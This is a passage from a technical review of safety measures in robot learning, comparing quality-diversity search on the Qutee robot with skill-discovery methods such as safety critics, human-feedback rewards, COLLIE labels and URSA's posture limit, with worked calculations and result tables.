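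The simulated test could not separate the effect of the filter from that of recovery, but on Qutee, recovery accounted for nearly all of the difference in how long the robot could keep learning. Smith and colleagues do not report how often the robot crossed the inner circle, so the filter may still have reduced the number of recoveries in the full version.

### The same coverage from fewer trials

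Smith and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "dynamics awareness and a recovery policy are required" for the best archives on a physical robot. The comparison supports this for recovery but not for the model, because with recovery in place, the versions with and without the model had equivalent coverage and maximum fitness. In the paper's closing section, they claim only that recovery is necessary and that the model improves data efficiency, which fits the results better.

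Both versions had two hours. With the model, the robot ran 600 trials of five seconds each, which took 50 minutes. The other 70 minutes, or about 70 seconds for every ten trials, went mainly to training the model and predicting candidates. Without the model, the robot walked almost the entire time.

The gap in trials may be smaller than it looks. Only about 40 behaviours beyond the 1,400 counted would fit in two hours. The version without the model had no filter, so it must have needed recovery fairly often. The 1,400 therefore probably include recovery moves, which are not new gaits.

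Even at face value, 600 trials against 1,400 is a reduction by a factor of only 2.3. In Lim and colleagues' simulations, the same kind of model reduced the number of trials by a factor of about 20. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the simulated search ran for tens of thousands of trials and gave the model far more data. No one measured how many trials each version on Qutee needed to reach a given coverage, so the version without the model might have reached its final coverage well before the end, or might still have been improving.

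If the robot is limited by the hours available, the simpler version did just as well without any neural networks. The full method is more attractive if the limit is the number of trials the robot can survive, and Smith and colleagues argue that fewer trials mean a lower probability of damage. That is true if trials are equally risky in both versions, but the full method deliberately picks novel gaits. If these were more than 2.3 times as likely to damage the robot, the advantage would disappear. Smith and colleagues did not measure damage in either version.

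They also suggest training the model while the robot walks, which would close much of the gap in the number of trials. The robot might then build a better archive in two hours, but it would wear out its joints faster.

They report that the full method had more consistent QD-scores, but four runs per version are too few to say much about consistency. If scores are normally distributed, a standard test finds a difference only when one version's standard deviation is at least about four times the other's. Their plot shows positive QD-scores although the fitness is negative, so they must have shifted the fitness scale before adding it up.

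The best archive from the version without the model had more behaviours near the origin, meaning short moves, than the best archive from the full method. This is probably because the full method's novelty ranking favours longer moves once the archive has plenty of short ones, while random mutation has no such preference.

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), some of whom work in the same laboratory, cite the Qutee experiment in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* but still describe evolutionary methods as generally too inefficient for practical use on hardware. They instead train one neural network to perform many skills.

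### A maze with a small target

To test whether the archives were useful, Smith and colleagues had the robot cross a maze. The robot had access to the positions of the goal and the obstacles, and the planner from Reset-free Trial and Error chose one stored behaviour at a time. A test succeeded if the robot came within 5 cm of the goal and failed if it needed more than 100 behaviours (just over eight minutes of walking). They tested the solutions from each training run five times.

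Both versions with recovery reached the goal in fewer actions and less time than the versions without it. The small archives from the short runs often lacked a suitable move, so the robot got stuck in corners and hit obstacles. Leaving the zone early in training therefore made the robot less safe later.

The version without the model did slightly better than the full method. Smith and colleagues link this to the full method's preference for behaviours that the model predicts to be safe and novel. The small target may also have favoured an archive with many short moves. A robot 12 cm from the goal has to move between 7 and 17 cm in the right direction, so half-metre strides are of little help.

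Repeated measurement could be another reason. Without a filter, the robot probably needed recovery more often, and each recovery updated a stored behaviour. So its archive may have described its movements more accurately, which makes planning easier. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The difference may also be due to chance. In the hexapod maze of Allard and colleagues, archives produced by the same procedure gave widely varying results. With only four archives per version on Qutee, a slight lead is weak evidence that one method is better. The large deficit of the versions without recovery is more convincing, especially as they had so few trials to learn from.

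### Safety from engineering and safety from search

Much of the robot's protection was in place before the search began.

| Hazard during learning | What limited it | Source of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Legs striking the body | narrower joint ranges | engineering |
| Turning over | narrower hip swing, flat floor | engineering |
| Collisions | clear training area | engineering |
| Leaving the area | filter and recovery policy | search, with a map and motion capture |

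The comparison tests only protection against leaving the area. All four versions had the same joint limits, so it does not measure how many falls the limits prevented or how many useful gaits they excluded.

Even that protection depends on the motion-capture system. Outside the laboratory, a robot would have to estimate its own position, and its errors would accumulate. If each behaviour adds an error of 2 cm in a random direction, the typical error is 20 cm after 100 behaviours and 25 cm, the width of the recovery zone, after about 156. The robot might then leave the area while its map still showed it inside the inner circle. A search of 600 trials would need landmarks or some other way to correct the estimate.

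The robot could have fallen over while staying inside the circles, and Smith and colleagues do not say whether it did. A robot on its back would hardly move, so a rule based only on location would count it as safe. The motion-capture system recorded the robot's orientation, which would have been enough to detect this. Kim, for example, counts a simulated six-legged robot as stable only while its body tilts less than 45 degrees, its trunk stays more than 9 cm above the ground, and its torso does not touch the floor.

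Heat is another hazard that Qutee's safety measure leaves out. Nygaard and colleagues let their robot cool down whenever a motor went above 60°C. Qutee's motors got some rest while the robot paused for computation, but only in the versions with a model. Training the model during the walk would remove those pauses.

The same group also rewarded stability alongside speed, because selecting for speed alone favours gaits in which the robot nearly falls. Qutee's fitness is the heading error, which doesn't directly favour speed but also doesn't penalise gaits that nearly tip the robot over.

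The experiment also did not test learning among obstacles, on slopes or soft ground, near a drop, or with people nearby. The cables are themselves a hazard, as with Minitaur, though Smith and colleagues do not mention any tangling.

### Ten random gaits at the start

The robot, Qutee, is least protected at the start of a run, when it executes ten random controllers with no trained model and at most a few archived controllers that could bring it back. It left the recovery zone during this phase in one run, which failed before the search began.

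The comparison covers 16 training runs. If the failed start was a seventeenth, about 6 per cent of starts failed, but with so few starts the true failure rate could be between under 1 and 29 per cent.

The length of the random moves strongly affects this risk. If ten moves of equal length go in independent random directions and nothing brings the robot back, its typical distance from the start is √10, or about 3.2, times the length of one move. Moves of 10 cm would typically take it about 32 cm out, still within the inner circle. Moves of 24 cm would take it about 76 cm out, just past the outer circle.

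A person could remove most of this risk by putting the robot back in the centre after each of the first ten trials. This would take about five minutes at the pace of Nygaard and colleagues' experiment, and the robot could then continue alone. Even then, a single random gait could make it fall, and only the joint limits would protect it.

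## Skill discovery with a safety critic or human feedback

Each behaviour in Qutee's archive has its own controller. Unsupervised skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning, instead trains a single neural network to perform all the behaviours. The network receives the robot's state and a skill code z, and outputs motor commands. Each code should produce a different behaviour, so the codes serve the same purpose as the cells in an archive.

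All the skills share one network, so what it learns about balance from one skill can help with the others. But retraining the network to fix one unsafe skill may also change every other skill.

### Rewards for being different

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train such a network, DIAYN, without any task reward. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the robot's state and guesses which code is active. The policy earns

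r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true code, and p is the probability of drawing that code. With 100 equally likely codes, the reward is zero if the discriminator can only guess at random and 4.6 if it is certain and right.

This reward neither penalizes nor favors dangerous behavior. Once the discriminator can identify the skill with certainty, larger movements do not increase the reward. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained 100 skills on a simulated Unitree A1. When the discriminator received all the motion data, most skills consisted of standing still in different poses.

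Later methods reward distance to get the robot moving, and these are the ones that favour extreme motion. In Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), from *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022), a network φ maps each state to a point in the space of skill codes. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z, with ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

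If z has length 1 and stays the same throughout a trial, the rewards add up to (φ(end) − φ(start))ᵀ z. This sum can be as large as the distance between the first and last states, so it has no fixed upper limit. Suppose the state is the position of a box on a table, in metres. Pushing the box 10 cm gives a total reward of at most 0.1, while knocking it 80 cm away and onto the floor can give 0.8 or more.

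*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) describes a simulated cheetah robot that learned to roll in all directions because this maximised diversity. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) notes that skill discovery methods can also produce behaviours such as tripping and moving into pitfalls.

### A safety critic for a two-armed robot

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, combined LSD's reward with limits that the user writes down before training. They simulated AMBIDEX, a robot with two arms and 14 joints, which had to find many ways of pushing, grasping, flipping and turning a box. A state was unsafe if

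- a joint passed 95 per cent of its physical limit;
- a joint moved faster than 10 radians per second;
- a contact force on the robot reached 100 N;
- a hand moved faster than 2 m/s;
- the box left the area the arms could reach.

Let I(s) be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. A safety critic learns to predict future violations from

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over what may happen next and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If γ is 0.95 and a violation is certain in 10 steps, Q is 0.60. If the violation is 50 steps away, Q is only 0.08. The critic can therefore penalise the shove that sends the box towards the edge, and not just the moment when the box goes out of reach.

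The policy maximises the average of

Q_skill − λ(Q − ε)

where Q_skill is the expected diversity reward and ε is the risk the user accepts. The penalty weight λ adjusts itself during training, as it did for Minitaur's tilt limit. Unlike with that limit, a safe step cannot cancel an unsafe one, because I is never negative.

But the constraint applies to the average over all codes, so safe skills can still make up for unsafe ones. With ε at 0.05, about five skills in a hundred could fail every time if the others never did. Grillotti and colleagues' method constrains each skill separately.

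During training, each trial ran three random skills in sequence, for 100 steps each. One skill may leave the box near the edge of the workspace, where the next could push it out. The robot therefore learned skills that were safe to start from the states in which other skills ended. A robot that runs without resets also needs such skills.

### Safety and variety in the finished skills

Without the constraint, the skills kept pushing the box out of reach and exceeded the force limit. With the constraint, a lower ε gave a higher safety rate (the share of trials without a violation). Switching skills more or less often than in training hardly changed this rate. In sequences longer than those used in training, the rate gradually fell but stayed above 90 per cent. That is good for a simulator, but the same rate on a real robot could mean a violation in almost one sequence in ten.

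Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between the safety rate and the final diversity reward. The reward depended on how far the skills moved or turned the box, so safer skills apparently moved or turned it about as far as less safe ones. The researchers do not expect this to hold for every robot or every set of limits, and they did not measure the number of distinct behaviours, which is what an archive's coverage measures.

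Kim and colleagues then reused the skills in three tasks: moving the box to a target position, turning it to a target orientation, and doing both. For each task, a new policy learned which skill code to use, with no safety term in its reward. They compared this with the same procedure using unconstrained skills, and with a policy that learned the task and the safety critic together from scratch.

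The policy with the safe skills did best on both performance and safety. The unconstrained skills had a safety rate of almost zero. They also led to slower learning, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the safety limits sped up learning by leaving fewer actions to search through.

These tasks are a harder test than random sequences, because a policy that selects skills to earn reward may select the ones that break the limits. The limits also restrict which tasks the skills can be used for. Kim and colleagues note that a rule that keeps the box within reach makes no sense if the robot has to throw the box.

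### Unsafe training

The finished skills were safe, but training them was not, because the critic began with no knowledge of the limits and learned them from violations. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) point out in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* that the method does not enforce safety during exploration. The later tasks were different because the robot already had safe skills when it began to practise those tasks.

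The violations did no harm because Kim and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and left the transfer to a real robot for future research. Training took 12 hours on one graphics processor, with 16,000 simulated robots running in parallel. One round of 300 steps per robot gives 4.8 million steps in total. If each step lasts a hundredth of a second, a single real robot would need more than 13 hours to complete the same number.

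Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues move the dangerous part of learning into a separate first phase, training a safety policy in simulation, where mistakes can't damage a robot. A second policy then explores, and the safety policy takes over whenever its critics predict that it might otherwise be unable to prevent a failure. The critics predict a distribution of outcomes, so the switch can depend on, for example, the worst 10 per cent instead of the average.

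The safety policy resembles the recovery policy on the A1. In tests with a simulated cart-pole and a simulated drone, it greatly reduced mistakes while the explorer still covered much of the goal space. Both phases were in simulation, so the tests do not show how the safety policy would perform across the reality gap.

### Twenty hours with a real quadruped

Sharma, Ahn and colleagues ran skill discovery on real legged robots in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), three years before the AMBIDEX experiment. Their algorithm, off-DADS, rewards a movement if it can be predicted from the skill code and other codes would have led somewhere else. It predicts only the robot's horizontal position, so the skills differ mainly in where they take the robot. Off-DADS also learns from data collected by earlier versions of the policy, which in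 simulation made it up to four times as efficient as its predecessor.

Two D'Kitty quadrupeds, with 12 joints each, trained in a walled area of 4 by 4 m under motion capture. For safety, walls kept the robots in, an overhead support held their cables, and an episode ended when the body tilted more than about 25 degrees. Because a fall cut off further reward, the robots learned to stay upright within the first hour. They developed a regular gait after five or six hours and moved reliably in different directions after about 16 hours.

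Training took 20 hours over three days, including repairs, and produced around 300,000 steps, or about eight hours of movement at ten steps per second.

People had to supervise the whole process. Sharma and colleagues tried a scripted stand-up routine, but it was slow and did not always work. When a person set the robot upright instead, the software sometimes started the next episode too early. Random movements loosened screws and wore out motors until the researchers limited the motors' power. Collisions between the robots also became more likely as they learned to walk farther, so the researchers removed one robot from the area two fifths of the way through.

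Sharma and colleagues do not report how often people intervened. Their 300,000 steps, at no more than 200 per episode, amount to at least 1,500 episodes. If one in ten episodes had needed help, people would have intervened at least 150 times. Minitaur learned to walk in two directions without anyone touching it.

Training eventually ended for lack of space. Using the finished skills, the robot covered an average of 2.17 m in 10 seconds. At that speed, a robot that starts at a random point in a 4 m square and walks straight in a random direction stays inside for 6 seconds from about 62 per cent of starts, and for 10 seconds from about 40 per cent. It almost never stays inside for 20 seconds, the original length of an episode.

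The researchers enlarged the area and gradually shortened the episodes from 20 to 6 seconds, but the short episodes began to harm learning. They stopped while the reward was still rising. Off-DADS had no scheduler to steer the robot back to the middle and no filter to delay long moves, so the robot had more trouble staying within the location limit as its skills improved.

The robot fell once in 20 ten-second test runs with random skills, so the true fall rate per run could be anywhere from well under 1 to 25 per cent. The robot had learned several gaits, partly because the cables held it back in some places. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) describe the skills as relatively simple and note that they contain undesirable motions.

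### Comparing paths during training

Both the AMBIDEX limits and D'Kitty's tilt limit came from people who had to guess the hazards beforehand. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, object that such rules cannot cover unforeseen dangers that the robot finds later. In their method, HaSD, a person watches the training and repeatedly chooses the better of two short pieces of behaviour. A reward model learns to predict these choices. If it gives the pieces total scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

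exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A lead of 2 points means an 88 per cent chance. The policy maximises αr_H + r_D, where r_H is the learned preference reward, r_D is LSD's diversity reward, and α sets how much the preferences count.

A weighted sum of diversity and preference rewards sets no fixed limit on how dangerous a skill can be. Suppose a path through a hazard earns 3 more points of diversity reward than the path around it, but 10 fewer points of preference reward. If the preference reward is weighted by α = 0.2, as in most of the experiments, the dangerous path still scores 1 point higher overall, while at α = 0.5 it scores 2 points lower.

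The main test used a simulated point in a round room with four hazardous areas. A formula replaced the person and ranked paths higher if they led far from the start and avoided the hazards. Afterwards, a controller with no information about the hazards combined the learned skills to reach random goals.

| Method | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
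| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD reduced the cost by 44 per cent and reached almost as many goals as LSD. SMERL, which optimises for high reward first and variety second, was even safer, but its skills covered less of the room and missed almost a third of the goals.

Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a version that receives α as an input, so the user can choose the balance after training. At α = 0, the skills spread across the whole room, including the hazards. Coverage shrank as α rose, because the hazards lay in places that the diversity reward encouraged the point to cross.

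### How much feedback people have to give

With 40 comparisons, HaSD's skills avoided the hazards no better than LSD's, but results improved with 400 and 1,400 comparisons. To test HaSD with human answers, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour. A reward model trained on these answers replaced the formula and gave similar but noisier results.

They could answer quickly because they were judging pictures of paths. A picture can show that a path crosses a hazard, but not how hard a foot strikes the ground or how much torque a joint bears. For a legged robot, a person would need video or force measurements, so each answer would take longer.

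A varied set of skills also needs more human comparisons. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, show that the more kinds of behaviour there are, the less likely a comparison is to be informative about a relevant one. They propose that people name the behaviour instead.

Human feedback doesn't make training safe either. In the extended version of *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, the policy explores without guidance for the first 30,000 steps in the round room and 150,000 with simulated robots, so that people have something useful to compare. A person can mark a new hazard only after the robot has run into it.

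The evidence for legged robots is also weak. In a room with hazards, HaSD balanced coverage and hazard costs better than LSD for a simple point robot and a racing car. With another car and two four-legged robots, LSD itself failed to learn useful movement, so coverage and hazard costs were both low.

### Forty labels

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, reduced the feedback to 40 labels for most tasks. The labeller marks a segment of 20 states as good, neutral or bad. COLLIE arranges states so that those the robot can reach from each other in a few steps lie close together, then estimates the desirability of any state from the nearest labelled ones. Let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the distances to the nearest bad, neutral and good states. The weight of a state is

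w = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

and COLLIE multiplies the diversity reward by w. A state at distances of 0.5, 2 and 3 from bad, neutral and good ones gets a weight of 0.30. If the distances to bad and good are the other way round, the weight is 1.70.

The weight is always positive, so entering a hazard reduces the reward for moving on but never brings a penalty. A robot may still cross a hazardous area if the reward on the other side is large enough.

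Luan and colleagues tested COLLIE only in simulation, where a program supplied the labels. They measured what share of the places the finished skills visited was safe. METRA, the baseline in the table, rewards distance without using labels. The trained-network method is the one from *Do's and Don'ts*, adapted to learn from labels collected during training.

| Task | METRA | Trained network | COLLIE |
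|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, go north | 20.4% | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| Ant, stay in range | 23.9% | 36.7% | 80.9% |
| Ant, avoid holes | 74.7% | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| Quadruped, go north | 21.1% | 76.0% | 87.6% |
| Humanoid, avoid holes | 82.3% | 84.2% | 90.5% |

The last two tasks used camera images and 100 labels. The percentages count places, not visits, so they do not measure how often a robot entered a hazard.

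A robot can also achieve a high share by hardly moving. DIAYN scored 100 per cent on avoiding holes with the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, but its count of safe places visited minus unsafe ones was about 4, compared with 1,149 for COLLIE. COLLIE was less reliable with fewer labels. When the Ant had to go north, COLLIE's count fell from 1,333 with 40 labels to 801 with 10, and the results varied widely between runs.

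### A style reward on ANYmal

Cathomen and colleagues trained skills for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, without a safety critic or safety labels. They added a separate "style" reward for a stable posture such as standing still. The policy receives the weight of this reward as an input, so an operator can increase the weight to keep the robot close to safe behaviour. Fixed penalties also discourage high joint torques and speeds in every skill.

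They compared five simulated training runs with the style reward to five without it. An illegal contact occurs when the trunk or an upper or lower leg touches something it should not.

| Measure | Without style | With style |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with illegal trunk contact | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Steps with illegal lower-leg contact | 0.75% | 0.12% |
| Steps with illegal thigh contact | 4.04% | 0.03% |
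| Match between code and direction of travel | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy in identifying turning skills | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The style reward made the skills safer and easier to tell apart. The last two rows measure how consistently a code produces its own behaviour, not the range of behaviours the skills cover, so they are weaker evidence of variety than an archive's coverage would be.

With skills learned in simulation, the real ANYmal-D walked, tilted, ducked and turned on command without further training. Cathomen and colleagues do not report contact or fall rates for the real robot.

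A robot that keeps a stable posture can still hit objects around it. When Cathomen and colleagues added a 10 kg box to the simulation and rewarded varied box positions, the robot often moved the box by ramming it. In another simulation with fixed obstacles, it did not learn to avoid them. The researchers conclude that such tasks need further guidance, and they list hard safety guarantees among the things their method still lacks.

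## URSA: skill discovery on a real quadruped with a posture limit

Grillotti and colleagues trained a physical Unitree A1 for five hours without a simulator, whereas ANYmal-D learned its skills in simulation. They work in the laboratory that ran the Qutee experiment. Their method, URSA (Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition), trains one network to perform many skills, but it also keeps an archive, as a QD search does. Its safety limit is that the robot should keep its trunk upright.

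### Skills as averages

URSA describes each moment of movement with a few numbers, the feature φ, and defines a skill z as the average of φ over time. For example, if φ records which feet touch the ground, z = (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) describes a robot that has its left feet down 80 per cent of the time and its right feet down 30 per cent, which is probably a limp. The policy receives the robot's state and a target z, and has to move the robot so that the average of φ matches z.

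This requires a forecast of the average. Successor features provide one by adding up future features, with later ones counting less:

ψ(s, z) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)ψ is a weighted average of future features. With URSA's γ of 0.995 and 20 motor commands per second, the weight halves about every seven seconds.

Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, used this forecast in QDAC, the algorithm on which URSA builds. A simpler method would penalise the distance between φ and z at every moment, but that fails for many targets. Suppose one foot should be on the ground 60 per cent of the time, and its feature is 1 when it touches the ground and 0 when it doesn't. A foot that never leaves the ground is always 0.4 away from the target. A foot that meets the target exactly is 0.4 away for 60 per cent of the time and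 0.6 away for the rest, an average of 0.48. The momentary penalty therefore favours the wrong gait. With the forecast, the error is 0.4 for the first foot and zero for the second. In QDAC's simulated tests, versions with the momentary penalty could learn only gaits in which each leg was always or never on the ground.

QDAC needs a person to define the features. URSA can also learn them with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the original from them. On the A1, the autoencoder compresses 12 joint angles and the trunk's height into two numbers, so a skill is roughly an average pose.

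Two gaits with the same average pose count as the same skill, even if one is much faster. Standing still in that pose also counts as that skill. The policy is rewarded for forward speed, so it should learn the fastest gait for each average pose. This is an advantage over purely diversity-driven skills such as those of Cui and colleagues, in many of which the robot stood still.

### Practice on predicted movement

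Five hours at 20 commands per second give 360,000 steps. URSA aims for 512 distinct skills, so each skill gets about 700 steps, or 35 seconds of real movement. By comparison, Minitaur needed 80,000 steps for each walking direction.

URSA needs so little data because the skills share a network and most of the practice takes place in a world model, a learned dynamics model that predicts the robot's future in a compressed form instead of predicting every sensor reading. The world model comes from *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), which trained an A1 to walk in about an hour. The robot started on its back, rolled onto its feet within the first five minutes, and learned to stand up 20 minutes later. A standard learning algorithm without a world model learned only to roll over.

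URSA uses one process to move the robot and collect data and another to train the networks, so the robot, unlike Qutee, does not have to pause. Each predicted run lasts 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, and learned critics estimate what would follow. A batch of 1,024 such runs totals almost 13 minutes of walking.

A fall in a predicted run is harmless, but the policy still has to run on the real robot. URSA's posture limit works only through training, with no filter to reject a risky command and no recovery policy to take over before a fall. As with AMBIDEX, the networks learn the limit mostly from violations, but in URSA the violations are real falls.

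### An archive of safe moments

At every step, URSA checks whether the robot's state is safe, and the feature φ becomes a candidate for the archive only if it is. The archive holds 4,096 entries, so at 20 candidates per second, less than four minutes of safe movement would fill it.

Once the archive is full, URSA temporarily adds each new candidate, measures the distance from every entry to its nearest neighbour, and removes the entry with the smallest distance. For example, a full archive might have four entries, at 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If a new candidate arrives at 0.7, the closest pair is 0.4 and 0.5, so URSA removes one of them and keeps the candidate. A candidate at 0.88 would instead form the closest pair with 0.9, and removing either one would leave the archive almost unchanged.

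URSA measures these distances relative to the archive's spread in each direction, so the units of a feature do not matter. The rule aims at an even spread, which Grillotti and colleagues express as high entropy of the distribution q from which URSA draws its targets. Writing dᵢ for the distance from entry i to its nearest neighbour, N for the number of entries and Σ for the covariance matrix that q uses, they derive the lower bound

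H(q) ≥ −(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−dᵢ²/2)) + ½ log det Σ + constant

Larger distances raise the bound, so removing the most redundant entry should raise it too. The argument assumes that one replacement barely changes Σ.

The entries store targets for the shared policy rather than controllers, and unlike entries in a MAP-Elites archive, they do not compete on performance. Each entry comes from a single moment, while a skill is an average over time. The robot may therefore have passed through a pose for a twentieth of a second without being able to walk with that pose as its average.

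To draw a new target, URSA picks an archive entry at random and adds Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise is the archive's own spread multiplied by

h = N^(−1/(D + 4))

where D is the number of features. With 4,096 entries and two features, h is exactly a quarter. About one target in seven then lies more than half a standard deviation of the archive away from the entry it came from. This noise lets the robot try variations on what it has already done, but URSA does not check the resulting target for safety. A target just beyond the edge of the archive may lie in a region that the robot has reached only while falling.

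The robot follows each target for 250 steps, or 12.5 seconds, and then receives another. Five hours of uninterrupted movement would allow 1,440 targets.

### Safety first, then the skill, then the reward

For every target, URSA tries to solve the problem

maximise V(s, z)

subject to ‖(1 − γ)ψ(s, z) − z‖ ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0

V is the expected discounted reward, and C is the expected discounted cost of unsafe states, which a safety critic estimates. The tolerance δ is the maximum distance allowed between the forecast and the target. Without this limit, one gait could count as a match for many targets. URSA sets δ to half the distance there would be between neighbouring entries if the archive held only 512, evenly spread. With two features, this is 1.4 times the average distance between neighbours in the full archive.

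The usual way to handle constraints is to subtract them from the reward with two multipliers, λ₁ for the skill and λ₂ for safety. Grillotti and colleagues found training more stable with a different objective, in which both multipliers stay between 0 and 1:

J = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)V − λ₁(1 − λ₂)(‖(1 − γ)ψ − z‖ − δ) − λ₂C

The three weights always add up to 1. The following multipliers are invented, but they show how the weights shift.

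| Situation | λ₂ | λ₁ | Weight on safety | Weight on skill | Weight on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit broken | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Safe, but wrong skill | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Safe and on target | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Safety has to take priority over the skill because joint angles don't show which way up the robot is. A robot lying on its back could move its legs around the target pose and match most of the feature. The skill has to take priority over the reward because otherwise the policy would use its fastest gait for every target.

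The weights in URSA's objective also let safety override a large reward, because the weight on V falls to zero as λ₂ approaches 1. Suppose a gait earns 3 points per step. At γ = 0.995, V is 600, whereas the cost used for the A1 can never add up to more than 140. If V kept its full weight and λ₂ could not exceed 1, the reward would outweigh the cost. At λ₂ = 0.5, a large reward may still do so, unless the software rescales the two.

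Neural networks compute both multipliers from the state and the target skill, so URSA can put more weight on safety for one unstable gait, or only in the states where that gait is about to fail. Unlike with the two-armed AMBIDEX robot, a safe skill cannot make up for an unsafe one.

### What the posture limit permits

For the main experiment, a state is safe if an uprightness score u is above 0.7, and the cost of a state is

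c = 0.7 − u

This cost is negative whenever the robot is upright, so upright time earns credit that can pay for falls. Ignoring the discount, take a robot that is fully upright (u = 1) for 70 per cent of the time and fully fallen (u = 0) for the other 30 per cent. Its average cost is

0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

so it just meets the limit, although it spends 18 seconds of every minute on the ground. The constraint bounds an average and does not forbid falls. Minitaur's tilt limit had the same weakness.

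The tilt the limit allows depends on the formula for the score. Grillotti and colleagues do not print one, but they base this part of their reward on DayDreamer. In that paper, Wu and colleagues print the score as (cos θ − 1)/2, where θ is the tilt of the trunk. That formula would give zero for an upright robot and −1 for one on its back, so no posture would reach 0.7. The minus sign is presumably a misprint for a plus. With the score as u = (1 + cos θ)/2, the limit works out as follows.

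| Posture | Score | Cost | Longest share of time allowed, if otherwise upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1.00 | −0.30 | no limit |
| Tilted by 45° | 0.85 | −0.15 | no limit |
| Tilted by 66° | 0.70 | 0 | no limit |
| On its side | 0.50 | +0.20 | 60% |
| On its back | 0 | +0.70 | 30% |

If URSA uses this score, its threshold is very loose compared with the 15 to 30 degrees allowed for Minitaur and the D'Kitty robots. A walking robot that tilts by 60 degrees has almost certainly begun to fall, but URSA would still count its state as safe. The score also ignores height, so a robot lying flat on its belly gets the maximum score.

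Discounting makes the limit depend on when a fall happens. The constraint applies to the forecast from each state, including the first moment of a fall. If the robot lands on its back, the discounted cost stays at or below zero as long as it gets up within about 3.6 seconds and then stays upright for good. If it lands on its side, it has about nine seconds. If an upright robot is going to fall on its back and never get up, the forecast stays within the limit until about 12 seconds before the fall. The limit therefore discourages long falls more than brief ones, although a brief fall can damage the hardware just as much, because the damage comes mostly from the impact, which the cost does not measure.

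The loose threshold also affects the archive. A falling robot passes through every tilt from 0 to 66 degrees, and URSA would accept features from all of these moments. The robot's legs are probably in unusual positions during a fall, and the archive favours unusual features. So an archive that admits only safe states can still contain poses from the start of a fall. This isn't necessarily dangerous, because the policy may find a way to walk upright with its joints near the same angles.

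The posture limit should reduce coverage only slightly. The features describe joint angles and height but not tilt, so forbidding a tilted trunk does not directly remove any target.

### A stricter cost for velocity skills

In a second task, Grillotti and colleagues used a cost without this loophole. The features were forward speed and turning speed, defined by hand, and the robot had to hit chosen combinations of the two. Safety depended on four scores, for the trunk, the hips, and the upper and lower leg joints:

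c = Σⱼ max(0.7 − rⱼ, 0)

This cost is never negative, so time spent upright cannot offset time spent fallen. Each score also counts as zero until the ones before it exceed 0.7. A robot on its back therefore incurs a cost of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 per step, and the robot that spends 30 per cent of its time there averages 0.84. The discounted sum is zero only if the robot never leaves the safe states, so in theory this version forbids every fall.

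It also restricts the legs much more. In DayDreamer's formulas, a hip score of 0.7 means the four hip joints are on average 0.3 radians (17 degrees) from their standing position. If URSA uses similar formulas, such a limit would rule out many of the unusual poses that the first task was meant to find. The limit does less harm when the features are speeds, because a robot can reach many speeds with ordinary leg positions.

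A zero limit is also hard to train with, because a policy that is still learning will break it and a learned critic will rarely predict a cost of exactly zero. The safety multiplier may then stay high and leave little weight for the skill and the reward. The average-based cost avoids this problem because the robot can satisfy it while still falling occasionally. Grillotti and colleagues did not try both costs on the same task, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

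The velocity skills covered a broad range of speeds, but their errors grew as the targets moved away from zero, especially for forward speed. Grillotti and colleagues suggest that the robot could reach some speeds briefly but not sustain them. Such speeds could still become targets because URSA stores single moments as targets.

### DOMiNiC, the near-optimal alternative

The two baselines were DayDreamer, which learns a single gait, and DOMiNiC, which Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues developed for the four-legged robot Solo12 (*Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, 2023).

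DOMiNiC first trains an expert only to maximize reward. It then looks for different skills that each earn at least a set fraction of the expert's reward. If that fraction is 0.9 and the expert earns 10 points, a gait must earn at least 9 to qualify. URSA would also train a slower gait that earns 6, provided it is safe and matches a target.

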